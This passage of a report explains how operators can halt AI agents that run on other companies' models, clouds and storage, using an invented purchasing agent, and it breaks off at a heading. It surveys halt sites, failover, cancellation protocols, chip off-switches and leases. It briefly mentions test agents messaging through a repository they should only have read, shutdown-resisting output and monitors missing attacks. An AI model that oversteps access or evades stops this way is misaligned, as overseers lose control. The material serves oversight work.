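# Keeping an AI System Stoppable When It Depends on Other Companies' Compute, Storage and Models

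## Where can an AI system that runs on other companies' machines be halted?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. The agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Few operators own every part of the system. They rent the model from one company and computing power from another, store their data with a third, and connect the system to services that belong to banks, suppliers and customers. A provider is any outside company that supplies part of the system.

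The developer, operator and infrastructure company can each halt only part of an AI system that runs on other companies' machines, which complicates the old safety requirement for a stop control. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, places the simplest such control, the red button beside an escalator, at one end of a scale. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and doing so is generally safe. A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process contains, so trained staff shut it down in a fixed order. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains behind it. An AI agent combines these difficulties, and a capable model may also produce output that works against the stop.

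Anyone who wants to stop an AI system that runs on other companies' machines has to know its halt sites, the places where a person can stop some part of it. They also need a working stop path, which is everything that has to function between the decision to stop and the system's last action. This includes the phone call that reaches the right employee, the password that opens the right console, the network in between, and the provider's system for accepting commands.

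### The parts and who runs them

The model itself only receives text and returns text, usually on servers that its provider runs. The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model, reads its output and acts on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the system around the model into a harness, a sandbox and a session. The harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the systems that handle them. The sandbox is an environment where the agent can run code and edit files, and the session is a running log of everything that has happened.

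An operator may run the agent program on a rented server or leave that to the model provider too. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents a hosted service of this kind, in which the harness runs apart from the sandbox. Older agents often kept both in one container, a sealed package of software on a server, so the run ended if the container stopped. This made runs less reliable but easier to halt.

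The program needs tool connections to affect anything outside its own server. These are interfaces for tasks such as searching a database or instructing a bank. Most require a credential, which is a key, token or login session that lets a program use an account. Storage holds what must outlast a single run, such as the agent's notes and its queue of waiting jobs. For a large task, the agent may also start sub-agents, which each do part of the work and may run on other servers with their own credentials.

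A model's output is only text until an agent program acts on it. Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model emits a request, and whether a message goes out depends on the program that holds the mail account. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has an effect only if the program executes it. The program is a good place to intervene because it is conventional software. Whatever the model produces, someone can stop the program by revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection. However, there are usually several programs involved, and different firms may run them. One drives the model, others carry its tool calls, and others receive those calls.

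### An invented example: the purchasing agent

A hypothetical furniture maker leaves its routine buying to an AI agent. The agent reads stock figures, requests prices from suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. It calls company A's language model and switches to company B's when A's does not respond. The agent program runs on cloud C, and company D stores the agent's memory and job queue. The agent pays through an interface that the furniture maker's bank provides, and it orders by email and through suppliers' web portals.

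At 10 a.m. the purchasing manager notices that the agent has misread a stock file and is buying ten times the timber the factory needs. By then one supplier has confirmed an order for 40 pallets, and the bank has accepted an instruction to pay €18,000 at 4 p.m. that day. The agent has also emailed a second supplier for a quote and written the wrong stock figure into its memory. Three more purchase jobs are queued at D, and a sub-agent on cloud C is comparing varnish prices.

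### Pausing, stopping, correcting and undoing

It is not obvious what the manager should ask for. She may want to pause the agent while someone checks the stock file, leaving everything in place so that it can resume afterwards. She may want to stop it permanently, in which case nothing that could restart it should remain. If the agent is otherwise sound, correcting it by supplying the right figure may be enough. She certainly also wants to undo the timber order, and pausing, stopping or correcting the agent won't do that.

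These aims conflict. A pause has to preserve the queue and the memory, while a permanent stop has to make them unusable. A correction needs a program that is still running and can take new input. Undoing the AI system's actions happens largely in other companies' systems and may require the same access to the bank and the supplier that a stop has just revoked, so a person needs separate access.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call a system interruptible if people can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point", through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Their definition appears in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They ask developers to provide graded responses, from throttling (slowing the agent down) and pausing, through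 isolation, to full termination. One of their cases is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which first limits the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves an irreversible kill switch for critical cases.

The paper cites mostly proposals for reversing an agent's actions. In one, Google Cloud calls for "agent undo stacks", which would bundle an agent's actions into chunks so that someone could reverse each chunk as a unit. The paper assigns the duty to revert an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the operator, the platform provider or both. This leaves a gap for the furniture maker, because neither it nor cloud C controls the timber supplier's order book.

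Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to undermine it. Interruptibility is a property of the whole arrangement of software, accounts and people, and an operator can improve it without knowing how corrigible the model is.

A halted system also needs a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stay halted without causing new harm. The purchasing agent has an easy one, since a factory can go a day without placing new orders, but other agents may not have one. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent that allocates energy has diverted power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes days to return.

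### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez lists six sites where such a system can be halted, and describes the list as schematic rather than complete. The numbering does not indicate an order of shutdown, and no single site is enough to stop the system completely.

A halt at the model stops it from generating new output. The model provider controls this point, but an operator can get much the same result for its own system by withdrawing its own key. The agent program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the model's last output was a request to pay an invoice, the program can pay it without calling the model again. In the example, the program also switches automatically to company B when company A stops responding.

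The operator usually has the most control at the tool interfaces. Cutting one off blocks the actions that go through it, whichever model proposed them. But there is rarely only one, and a program that meets a refusal may retry, substitute another tool or find a different route. If the furniture maker closes only the supplier portals, the agent can go on ordering by email. The service at the other end of a connection can also block the agent. The bank, for example, can refuse the agent's credential even when the furniture maker cannot reach cloud C.

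Either the operator or the cloud company can shut down the program's server, which stops whatever runs on it. The model remains available to everyone else who calls it, and the program can start again on another machine, sometimes with no human involved. Closing a program's window may not stop the program, though people may assume it does. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes background sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, which keep running with no terminal attached, so closing the window does not stop them.

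The system can also be halted at the servers that run the model, which the model provider normally controls too. An operator would struggle to tell this from a halt at the model, because in both cases requests go unanswered while the program keeps running, with its tool calls already issued. However, a provider can refuse one account and serve the rest, whereas shutting down servers cuts off everyone who relies on them. The model may still be available elsewhere, because several companies may sell the same one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models are also offered through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

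Those servers rely on specialised processors to do the model's calculations. Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the party in control, but regulators today have only export controls, which govern who may acquire a chip and cannot stop one that is already running. Even a perfect way to halt these processors would only cause another model outage for the furniture maker's agent program, because the program itself does not need them.

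The last place to halt the system is the power supply, which the utility or the data centre controls. Cutting the power stops the system in that building but leaves all its effects outside the building in place. It may also destroy or corrupt the logs, which are the furniture maker's quickest way to find out which orders someone now has to cancel.

Perez adds in a note that a group of agents can also be halted at the channel they use to communicate, which the list had missed. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents under test passed messages through a shared repository of software components that they should only have been able to read.

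### Storage and what it can restart

The six sites leave out storage, which can undo a halt made anywhere else because a program's saved state survives when someone kills the program. Job queues commonly hold a job until a program reports it finished, and hand it out again if no report arrives. Suppose the agent has just ordered the 40 pallets and the server goes down before the program can mark the job as done. The next copy of the program that connects to company D finds the job still open and may order the timber a second time. It will also work through the three jobs queued behind that one. A less obvious problem is that the memory holds the wrong stock figure, so an agent restarted from it would make the same mistake again, even on a new server and with B's model in place of A's.

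Cloud companies differ in whether ending a session also deletes its data. On AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the *EndSession* command stops a customer from adding to a session but leaves its content readable until a second command deletes it. Tencent Cloud's agent service gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends, according to Bengio and colleagues. Deletion removes the means of restarting, but it also destroys the evidence. An operator that wants to stop the action and keep a record of it will usually do better to freeze the queue and the memory, so that no program can read them, and to delete nothing yet.

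Freezing storage also has limits. A program that has already fetched a job may finish it from its own working memory, and its credentials stay valid.

### Each halt applied to the purchasing agent

The table shows what each halt would do to the invented agent if it were the only one made at ten o'clock.

| Halt | Who can make it | What it ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: A refuses the agent's requests | Company A, or the furniture maker by withdrawing its key | New output from A | Tool calls already issued; the program turns to B |
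| Tool interface: the agent loses its bank credential | The furniture maker or the bank | New payment instructions | Orders by email and portal; the €18,000 payment |
| Program's server on cloud C | The furniture maker or C | That copy of the program, and the sub-agent if it shares the server | The queue at D, from which a new copy can start |
| Model's servers at A | Company A | A's model, for all customers of those servers | The program and its issued calls; B's model |
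| Processors under A's model | Chip maker or regulator, if a working control existed | A's model on those chips | The program on C; B's model |
| Power at C's data centre | The utility or the data centre | Everything running in that building | The queue at D; the payment; copies elsewhere; the logs may be damaged |
| Storage at D | The furniture maker or D | Waiting jobs, and restarts from saved memory | The job in hand; all credentials |

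No measure in the table is certain to stop the buying. Revoking credentials comes closest, provided the furniture maker revokes all of them: the bank's, every supplier portal's, the mail account's, and any that a sub-agent holds. Without a valid credential, the program can't change anything at the bank or the suppliers, whichever model it calls and whichever server it runs on. Revoking them all is demanding because the list of credentials has to be complete, and a login session that is already open may outlast the credential used to open it. The program must also have no way of issuing itself a new credential.

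To halt the agent dependably, the furniture maker therefore revokes every credential the agent can use to act on the outside world, stops every copy of the agent program, including sub-agents, along with anything that would restart them, and freezes the queue and the memory at D. Either of the first two measures would end new outside action if carried out perfectly, and doing both limits the harm from a forgotten credential or copy. The freeze keeps the halt from being undone that evening. Cutting off the models at A and B adds less but is still worth doing, because it saves money and leaves any overlooked copy without a model to make its decisions.

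This combination requires cloud C, company D, the bank, the mail provider and each supplier portal to accept a command that morning, and the order of the commands can matter too. It does not affect the model's servers, the chips or the power, which the furniture maker does not control.

Even if all of this works, halting the system leaves residual effects: the messages, orders, jobs and changed records that remain afterwards. As Perez writes, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." The €18,000 payment is pending. The instruction is already in the bank's system and needs nothing more from the agent, so the payment will go through at four unless a person cancels it there first. The timber order is complete, and whether the supplier will take it back depends on the contract and goodwill. The email can't be recalled, and someone will have to deal with the quote when it arrives.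 The false stock figure is the easiest to repair because it is in an account that the furniture maker controls, but an operator who forgets to correct it will restart the agent with the error intact.

Speed makes this worse, because a stop that takes ten seconds to work is of limited use against an agent that finishes in five. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and unwinding the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

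If the furniture maker retires the agent altogether, it will have more to do. Bengio and colleagues list deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud and network resources, and preserving evidence for audit. They leave how to do this safely to future work, so an operator today will probably have to write its own procedure.

### What providers offer today

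Companies that sell models and computing have stop functions, many of which exist to protect the provider. Ansari compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS had documented by 22 May 2026. All four control which customers get access and limit how much each may use, but their other controls are uneven. Anthropic's usage policy sets out an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination, which its safeguards team applies. OpenAI documents how it retires a model, with advance notice by email and a transition period. AWS and Google rely on their standard procedures for withdrawing a service. Ansari finds that the four only partly provide an off-switch, and rates it "currently deployable" only in the sense that the technical means are in commercial use, which does not establish that they would work reliably as a safety measure.

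Such functions let a provider decide whom it serves. The furniture maker needs to be able to halt its own agent whenever it chooses, and customers can use some of the same controls. They can change certain usage quotas at AWS and Google, and OpenAI gives administrators an interface for managing keys and rate limits.

Throttling an AI system is a poor substitute for stopping it, though. Anthropic's entry tier allowed 50 requests a minute. If the purchasing agent needs five model calls to place an order, it can still place ten orders a minute at that rate. A program that exceeds its limit receives an error code and an indication of when to retry, and many programs then retry automatically.

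Where the provider also hosts the agent program, customers get commands that act on a run directly. The command described in AWS's *Stop a running session* immediately terminates an active session and cuts off any response still streaming from it. To use it, a customer needs a particular permission, the runtime's identifier and the session ID. An employee who notices a runaway agent but lacks any one of these has to find a colleague who has it. In Alibaba Cloud's *Manage Sessions*, an interrupt can end a batch of actions awaiting approval without terminating the session, while archiving or deleting the session terminates it.

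Status labels can also be misleading. Customers of Anthropic's hosted agents can archive and delete sessions, but Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that a session can show as "idle" while a workflow run is still open. A session marked "rescheduling" has hit a passing error and is retrying automatically. An employee who sees no session marked "running" in the console could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has halted.

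Each of these commands affects only the provider's own service. Terminating a session at AWS does not cancel a payment at the bank or close a login at a timber supplier. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that "no single actor controls the full stack", with developers, operators, platform companies and open-source projects each holding a different subset of the controls.

### Off-switches built into chips

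Some researchers would put a stop in the processors, below all of this software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the designs, the most detailed of which comes from the researcher James Petrie. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across a chip, would each control a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. Each block would hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes and can be topped up only with a new cryptographic licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the block would halt its piece of logic and the chip would fail. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half of one per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. A gentler scheme, described by the research organisation RAND, would let a chip with an expired licence keep running at 1 per cent of its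 normal performance.

Both designs turn permission to run into a lease, which lapses unless someone renews it. This reverses the usual default, in which a machine runs until someone orders it to stop, and it would work even if that order could not get through. Perez points out that the lease's value depends on who decides whether to renew it and what evidence they use.

None of this is available to an operator now. Ansari classes off-switches in chips as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls of this kind, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Cloud companies already widely suspend customer accounts, but this cannot stop a customer who moves to another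 country's provider or runs its own machines. Off-switches also face a political obstacle, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable. A company like the furniture maker would be unlikely to hold the licence, because the designs give that power to manufacturers, regulators or groups of governments, and the same chips would be serving many of company A's other customers at the same time.

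## Which design choices make stopping harder?

Engineers who run online services put much of their effort into keeping them running when a part fails. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, software engineers treat any single point of failure as a serious flaw and plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines, on purpose or by accident. An AI agent that runs on ordinary cloud services inherits these protections. If someone deliberately shuts off one of the services it needs, its program often can't distinguish this from a fault, because the service stops responding in both cases. The agent then works around the stop, as its developers programmed it to do with faults.

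Four techniques for handling failures account for most of the difficulty in stopping a system. A retry sends a failed request again, usually after a short wait. Failover switches to a substitute when the first choice stays unavailable. Automatic restart uses supervising software to start a new copy of a program whenever fewer than a set number are running. Replication keeps copies of a program or its data in several places, so that losing one does little damage.

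### Company A cuts off the purchasing agent

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing manager phones company A, which agrees to refuse the agent's requests. The agent program sends A the text of the task so far, as it does before every step, and receives an error. It retries, doubling the wait each time. After the fifth failure, it marks A as unavailable and switches to B's model, the next on its list. B's model receives the same text, including the wrong stock figure, and returns a request to order more timber. The program still holds the supplier's credential, so it places the order, while the furniture maker's dashboard shows what looks like a minute of slow responses.

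The manager then asks a colleague to kill the program on cloud C. The supervising software finds no copy running and starts another, which reads the agent's memory at company D and resumes the task. The colleague would first have to set the required number of copies to zero to make the halt last. A standby copy in a second data centre may have its own setting, which someone would also have to change.

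A developer could avoid some of this by making the program halt when an account is suspended, since providers can return different error codes for a suspended account and an overloaded service. But providers may also refuse requests because of an expired key or an unpaid bill, and a developer who wants reliability has good reason to have the program switch models in all these cases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Halting one component ends the process only if the remaining components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Company B's model is there so that the program does not depend on Company A.

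Retries can overload a service so badly that even the company running it struggles to restore it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how, on the night of 2 February 2026, a surge of traffic overloaded the service that gives identities to programs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Other components responded to the failures by retrying aggressively. Microsoft added capacity twice, and the backlog overloaded it both times. The service recovered only after engineers removed all traffic and let requests back in gradually. The queued operations then ran. An operator who halts one component but leaves its callers running should similarly expect requests to pile up and go through when the component returns.

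### Credentials and sub-agents

A key with no expiry date works until someone revokes it, so a key the furniture maker forgets may still open the supplier's portal a year later. Short-lived tokens are better, but they can keep working after the application is shut off. In early 2026 Microsoft began letting customers deactivate an application in Entra, its identity service. According to a notice reposted in cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Entra*, a deactivated application can't request new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until their normal expiry. If the purchasing agent's tokens last an hour, it could keep ordering for up to an hour after it is deactivated.

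Some software treats an expired credential as a fault to repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that Redshift, the company's data warehouse, automatically replaces a cluster's underlying server when the credentials on it expire without renewal. This is sensible for a data warehouse, but if the furniture maker ran its agent the same way, withdrawing the agent's credential would prompt the system to build a new server with a new credential.

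Sub-agents make a system harder to stop. If an agent shares its credential with the sub-agent that compares varnish prices, revoking that credential disables both. But a sub-agent with its own login keeps its access when the parent loses access, and it may have started further sub-agents. The parent program may hold the only complete list of them, in which case an employee who kills it first loses the quickest way to find the others.

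### Queued jobs, scheduled jobs and saved memory

A schedule can restart work after a halt even when the job queue is empty. The furniture maker might have a timer on cloud C that starts a reordering job every Monday at six. An employee checking for the agent on Sunday would find no running program or waiting job to stop, but the timer would still start the job the next morning.

Providers also work through backlogs automatically after an outage. When AWS had a major outage in October 2025, Lambda, its service for running short programs on demand, had trouble processing queued messages. AWS repaired the part that collects them at 4:40 a.m. and had cleared the backlog by 6:00 a.m. Most customers would want this, but anyone who had decided overnight that the waiting jobs should not run would have had to cancel them before the repair.

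Developers save an agent's progress after each step so that little work is lost in a crash. This also makes the agent harder to stop, because if one running copy is killed, a new copy can resume from the last saved step.

### Cancel messages that the receiver may ignore

An agent that has passed work to another company's software can often only ask it to stop. Many agent programs reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that calls the agent program the client and the tool's program the server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) makes support for cancelling optional. The client names the request to cancel, and the standard recommends but does not require that the server stop working on it and free the resources. The server may ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, if the request has already finished, or if the request "cannot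 be cancelled", which the standard does not define.

The client may never learn which of these happened. A server that cancels should send no response, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late. The purchasing agent could cancel an order and then discard the supplier's acceptance when it arrives a few seconds later. Over a web connection, a server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation. This helps an operator, because killing the agent program also sends a cancel signal for its open requests, though that signal is no more certain to stop the work than any other cancellation.

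That protection probably does not cover long jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that lets the server answer a request with a handle, which is a reference number for work that continues in the background. The server decides which requests to treat this way. Sending the handle completes the original request, so closing the connection afterwards cancels nothing. The client can still send a command to cancel the task, but the Model Context Protocol calls such cancellation "cooperative", and the task may run to completion anyway. The July 2026 revision also removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. If an employee kills the agent program before anyone has saved its handles, the furniture maker has no standard way to find out which tasks are still running.

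Agents from different companies can hand tasks to each other through another standard, Agent2Agent or A2A. It has a cancel command too, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is based on "opaque execution", which means that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools. A caller can't look inside the other agent to check whether it has halted or started sub-agents. The protocol also includes an error, TaskNotCancelableError, for attempts to cancel a task that does not allow it. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the cancel command says callers should expect no further updates on the task if the agent supports cancelling, but they would also see no updates from an agent that kept working silently.

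Receivers often have good reasons for this discretion. Abandoning a database change halfway can leave the records inconsistent, and a moving machine may need to finish a manoeuvre. Anduril, an American defence company, handles refusals more openly in its task-management software. Its *CancelTask* command takes effect at once if no agent has received the task yet. After that, the receiving agent decides whether it can cancel, and must give a reason if it can't. In the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to programming agents, a receiver that does not cancel sends its normal response. The sender then at least knows that the task wasn't cancelled, and can try to revoke the credential instead.

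### Permission to rent servers, and agents that pay their own way

Some agents can start new servers, which is useful when a job outgrows its machine. Cloud companies accept the same command from a program as from a person. Each new server is one more place to search, perhaps in another region and with its own credentials. If a fault made every server start another one every ten minutes, a single server would become 64 within an hour. Quotas usually stop this sooner, and all the servers still belong to the furniture maker's account, so whoever controls that account can shut them all down.

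Cloud companies normally cut off customers who don't pay, so a rented server eventually shuts down if its operator stops paying. An agent that pays for its own hosting removes this safeguard, because it can keep paying after its operator has stopped. If the agent also runs on machines that belong to many independent owners, no single party can switch them all off.

The components of such systems already exist. Developers have given agents cryptocurrency wallets, independent owners rent out computing power through online marketplaces, and experimenters have combined the two. It is much less clear whether any agent has covered its costs for long without a person adding money to the wallet. Such an agent would also still depend on services that could be cut off. If it calls a commercial model, the provider can refuse it, although running a freely downloadable model on a rented machine avoids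 this. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that distribution does not make a system inherently uncontrollable, provided that someone can isolate its parts and coordinate the shutdown. An operator can arrange that in advance with a handful of contracted providers, but it would be very hard to arrange with anonymous hosts.

### Why the controls can fail while the work goes on

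A provider may also fail to receive the operator's command, because a cloud service has two parts that can fail separately. The control plane takes commands to create, change, list and delete resources, and the data plane does the work, such as running a server or reading a file. To launch one server, the control plane has to find a machine with room, assign network connections, prepare a disk, generate credentials and apply security rules. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives this complexity as the reason control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes.

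The large cloud companies therefore make running workloads independent of the control plane. AWS calls this static stability, and its *Static stability* describes servers that stay up, and can even restart after a reboot, when the control plane is down and customers can't create, modify or delete anything. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, customers can likewise keep using their stored data while the control plane is down. Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* recommends that customers design their own systems so that no critical operation depends on creating a server or updating a permission. This is clearly right for a web shop, but it is a problem for an operator who needs to halt an agent, because the agent runs on the more dependable part of the cloud while the stop command relies on the less dependable part.

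Revoking a credential, the measure that came closest to stopping the purchasing agent, has the same weakness. AWS's *Appendix A*, on services that customers share across regions, warns that changes to users and permissions may fail when the identity service's control plane is impaired, while existing users and programs continue to pass the service's checks. AWS advises customers to create an emergency administrator account in advance and lock its credentials in a vault. That account would let a person into the system, but the control plane would still have to accept the change that removes the agent's permission. Closing an account depends on a control plane in northern Virginia, even for a customer whose servers are all in Europe.

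### The October 2025 outage

A delayed update can undo a stop if it sets the number of running copies of an AI system back to one after an employee has set it to zero. AWS traced its outage in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025 to a similar accident, involving two copies of an automated process that updated the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy had fallen behind and wrote an old plan over a newer one, because it had checked only at the start whether its plan was the latest. The other copy then deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the database in that region.

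Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the one that manages the physical machines on which customers' servers run. That service holds a lease on each machine and renews it by checking in every few minutes. These checks now failed, and leases expired over the next two and a half hours. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, whereas in the chip designs described earlier an expired licence halts the work. But once a machine's lease had expired, customers could not change the state of any server on it until the machine obtained a new one.

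Stopping a server is a change of state, so customers whose machines had lost their leases probably couldn't stop their servers through AWS's commands until the leases returned. AWS does not report how many stop commands failed, but it mentions servers terminated during the event, so at least some commands worked. Several other things an operator might need to stop a system were also unreliable that night.

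| What an operator might have needed | Trouble, in US Pacific time |
|---|---|
| Signing in to the management console with an ordinary user account | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. |
| Temporary credentials from the token service | 11:51 p.m. to 1:19 a.m., and 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. |
| Opening a support case | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |
| Changing the state of a server whose machine had lost its lease | Leases began to lapse after 11:48 p.m.; all were back by 5:28 a.m. |
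| Server commands in general | Raised error rates from 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. |

The support centre switched to its backup in another region as intended. Then a subsystem that holds account data began returning invalid responses, and the support centre turned legitimate customers away. Its designers had planned for the subsystem returning no usable response, but not for it returning wrong ones. A customer with a runaway agent at midnight could have found the console, the command interface and the support centre all failing at once, while the agent's server ran normally. Someone who could still log in to that server could presumably have stopped the agent from there.

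Other clouds have failed in similar ways. According to BTW Media, existing infrastructure largely escaped the primary failure in Google's outage of 12 June 2025, but the interfaces for managing identities, storage and networks returned errors. On 8 December 2025, customers of Azure's regions for the US government may have been unable to manage their services for about three hours through the web portal, the programming interface or either of two command-line tools. All four depend on the same control plane, so none can serve as a backup if it fails.

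Two weeks later, Microsoft had trouble with the service that grants employees temporary administrator roles. For more than ten hours, some customers had difficulty activating a role, which an employee may need to do before stopping anything. Attempts to deactivate a role manually could also fail, but roles that were due to expire still expired normally. This is decent evidence in favor of permissions that expire automatically.

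Outages like these are rare and last hours, so a given stop would seldom coincide with one by chance. But an outage could also make a stop necessary, by causing errors, delays and stale data that lead an agent to misbehave.

### When people come to need the system

A working stop is of little use if nobody dares to use it because there is no other way to get the work done. Suppose the purchasing agent runs well for three years, the two buyers who used to do its work leave, and no one keeps the list of suppliers' phone numbers. The manager can still halt the agent, but the factory will then run out of timber in a week. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative.

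On a larger scale, the obstacle is getting people to agree to a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that anyone who values what a shutdown would damage has a reason to oppose it, and asks who is included in the "we" who want to unplug the system. The essay predicts that pressure against unplugging will come as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts this as a way of losing control by accident, in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them or can't collectively decide to switch them off, even if the systems don't resist.

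### Testing the six properties

The forum essay groups the obstacles under six properties, any of which can make a system hard to unplug if it is strong enough. These properties overlap a good deal with the purchasing agent's problems.

| Property | Meaning | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | Effects arrive faster than people can react | Orders placed before the manager finishes a phone call |
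| Imperceptibility | People do not notice growing power or harmful ends in time | A misread stock file that looks like normal buying |
| Robustness | No single failure brings the system down | Retries, failover to B, restarts, saved memory |
| Dependence | Stopping it would harm other things people value | A factory with no human buyers |
| Defence | The system can deter or resist attempts to disable it | None in this example |
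| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Sub-agents and newly rented servers |

Robustness is the main obstacle to shutdown in this example. The essay explains that someone has to find every point of failure and then act on each one. It also predicted that developers would build robust systems without any prompting from the AI, because customers want reliability, and today's cloud services support that prediction. The essay was less accurate about expansion. It said that people rarely design systems to self-replicate, and expected self-replication to come mostly from mistakes, malice or much more capable AI. Developers now deliberately build limited forms of it, such as cloud software that adds copies of a program when demand rises and agents that start sub-agents.

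The six properties describe the system that someone wants to stop, so they don't naturally cover faults in the stop path, such as a control-plane outage, a token that still works after being revoked, or a cancel message that the receiver ignores. A slow, visible, fragile agent that nobody needs could still run for hours because its operator can't sign in. The properties are useful for judging whether to build or deploy a system, but an operator also has to examine the means of stopping it.

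### The case for redundancy

Running a system across several cloud companies or regions makes it harder to stop, but many advisers encourage it. After Azure's February 2026 outage, an analyst quoted in *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (Singal, 2026) recommended spreading work across several cloud companies. When Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models failed in Sweden that January, Microsoft suggested that customers keep connections in more than one region so they could switch.

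Political risk strengthens the argument for fallback models. Gartner's *First Take*, the advisory firm's response to a US bill that would let the government order AI models offline, calls for a "don't-trust-the-vendor" architecture. It recommends that a business run its own proxy, a program between its agents and the model providers, so that it can replace "Model A" with "Model B" or with an open model on its own servers. The security executives interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* also recommend alternative models and fallback plans. The danger is practical, as Anthropic's withdrawal of models in June 2026 showed. If a hospital or payroll office loses its only model overnight, the loss may do more harm than the fault that prompted the withdrawal.

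The advice to switch automatically to another provider is sound when an operator loses a provider for reasons unrelated to its own agent. It works badly when the provider cut off the agent because of what the agent was doing. Switching then carries the same faulty task to a new model and defeats a stop that may have been justified. An automatic switch can't reliably tell these cases apart, so an operator might reasonably let it handle timeouts and overloads but require a person to approve a switch after a suspension.

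Many companies also seem to be building redundancy before they have a way to stop their AI systems. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. It sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is large.

An operator can have both redundancy and a dependable stop if every route the agent might take requires one permission that the operator can revoke. The furniture maker can keep both models, two data centres and a standby copy, as long as none of them can act without that permission. Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and newly rented servers must require it too, and the agent must be unable to grant it to itself. A program that loses the permission must halt and stay halted, rather than retry or switch to another route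 as it would after an ordinary fault. A program that can't check its permission must do the same, since otherwise a network failure would free it from control. Gartner's proxy could enforce much of this if tool calls passed through it as well as model calls, and if no copy of the program could bypass it.

This arrangement deliberately creates a single point of failure, which reliability engineers have long tried to remove. If the check breaks, buying stops even though both models and both data centres are healthy. An operator can make the check more reliable but can't eliminate this risk, and an unwanted halt could be serious for a system that people depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can preserve an essential service during a shutdown, while extra instances of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt. For the furniture maker, a second copy of the agent would make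 the buying harder to interrupt, whereas an employee who can order timber by phone makes stopping the agent less disruptive and shares none of its faults.

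## How can an operator build a stop that works without the provider's help?

An operator can halt an agent without reaching any provider by giving the agent a lease like the one described earlier for chips. The agent can act only while the operator keeps renewing the lease, and it halts when the renewals stop for any reason. The computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 so that a file server could cope with client machines that had crashed or lost their connection. The server waited for the lease to expire and then continued without them.

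Suppose a small program at the furniture maker's head office renews the purchasing agent's lease every two minutes. The purchasing manager can stop the agent by switching that program off, without signing in to cloud C or reaching company A. A fire or a severed cable at the office would also end the renewals and stop the agent, even if nobody had decided to stop it.

A renewal shows only that the program sending it works, so the furniture maker must also decide who can withhold the renewal. Asking an employee to confirm every two minutes would soon fail. Bengio and colleagues note that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because people who see many prompts start to approve them without looking.

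Monitoring software could withhold the renewal instead, but it would miss some misbehaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's results for monitoring an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed half of the 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A reasonable compromise is to have the program renew every two minutes, but only during a shift that a named buyer opened that morning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

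### Which component enforces the expiry

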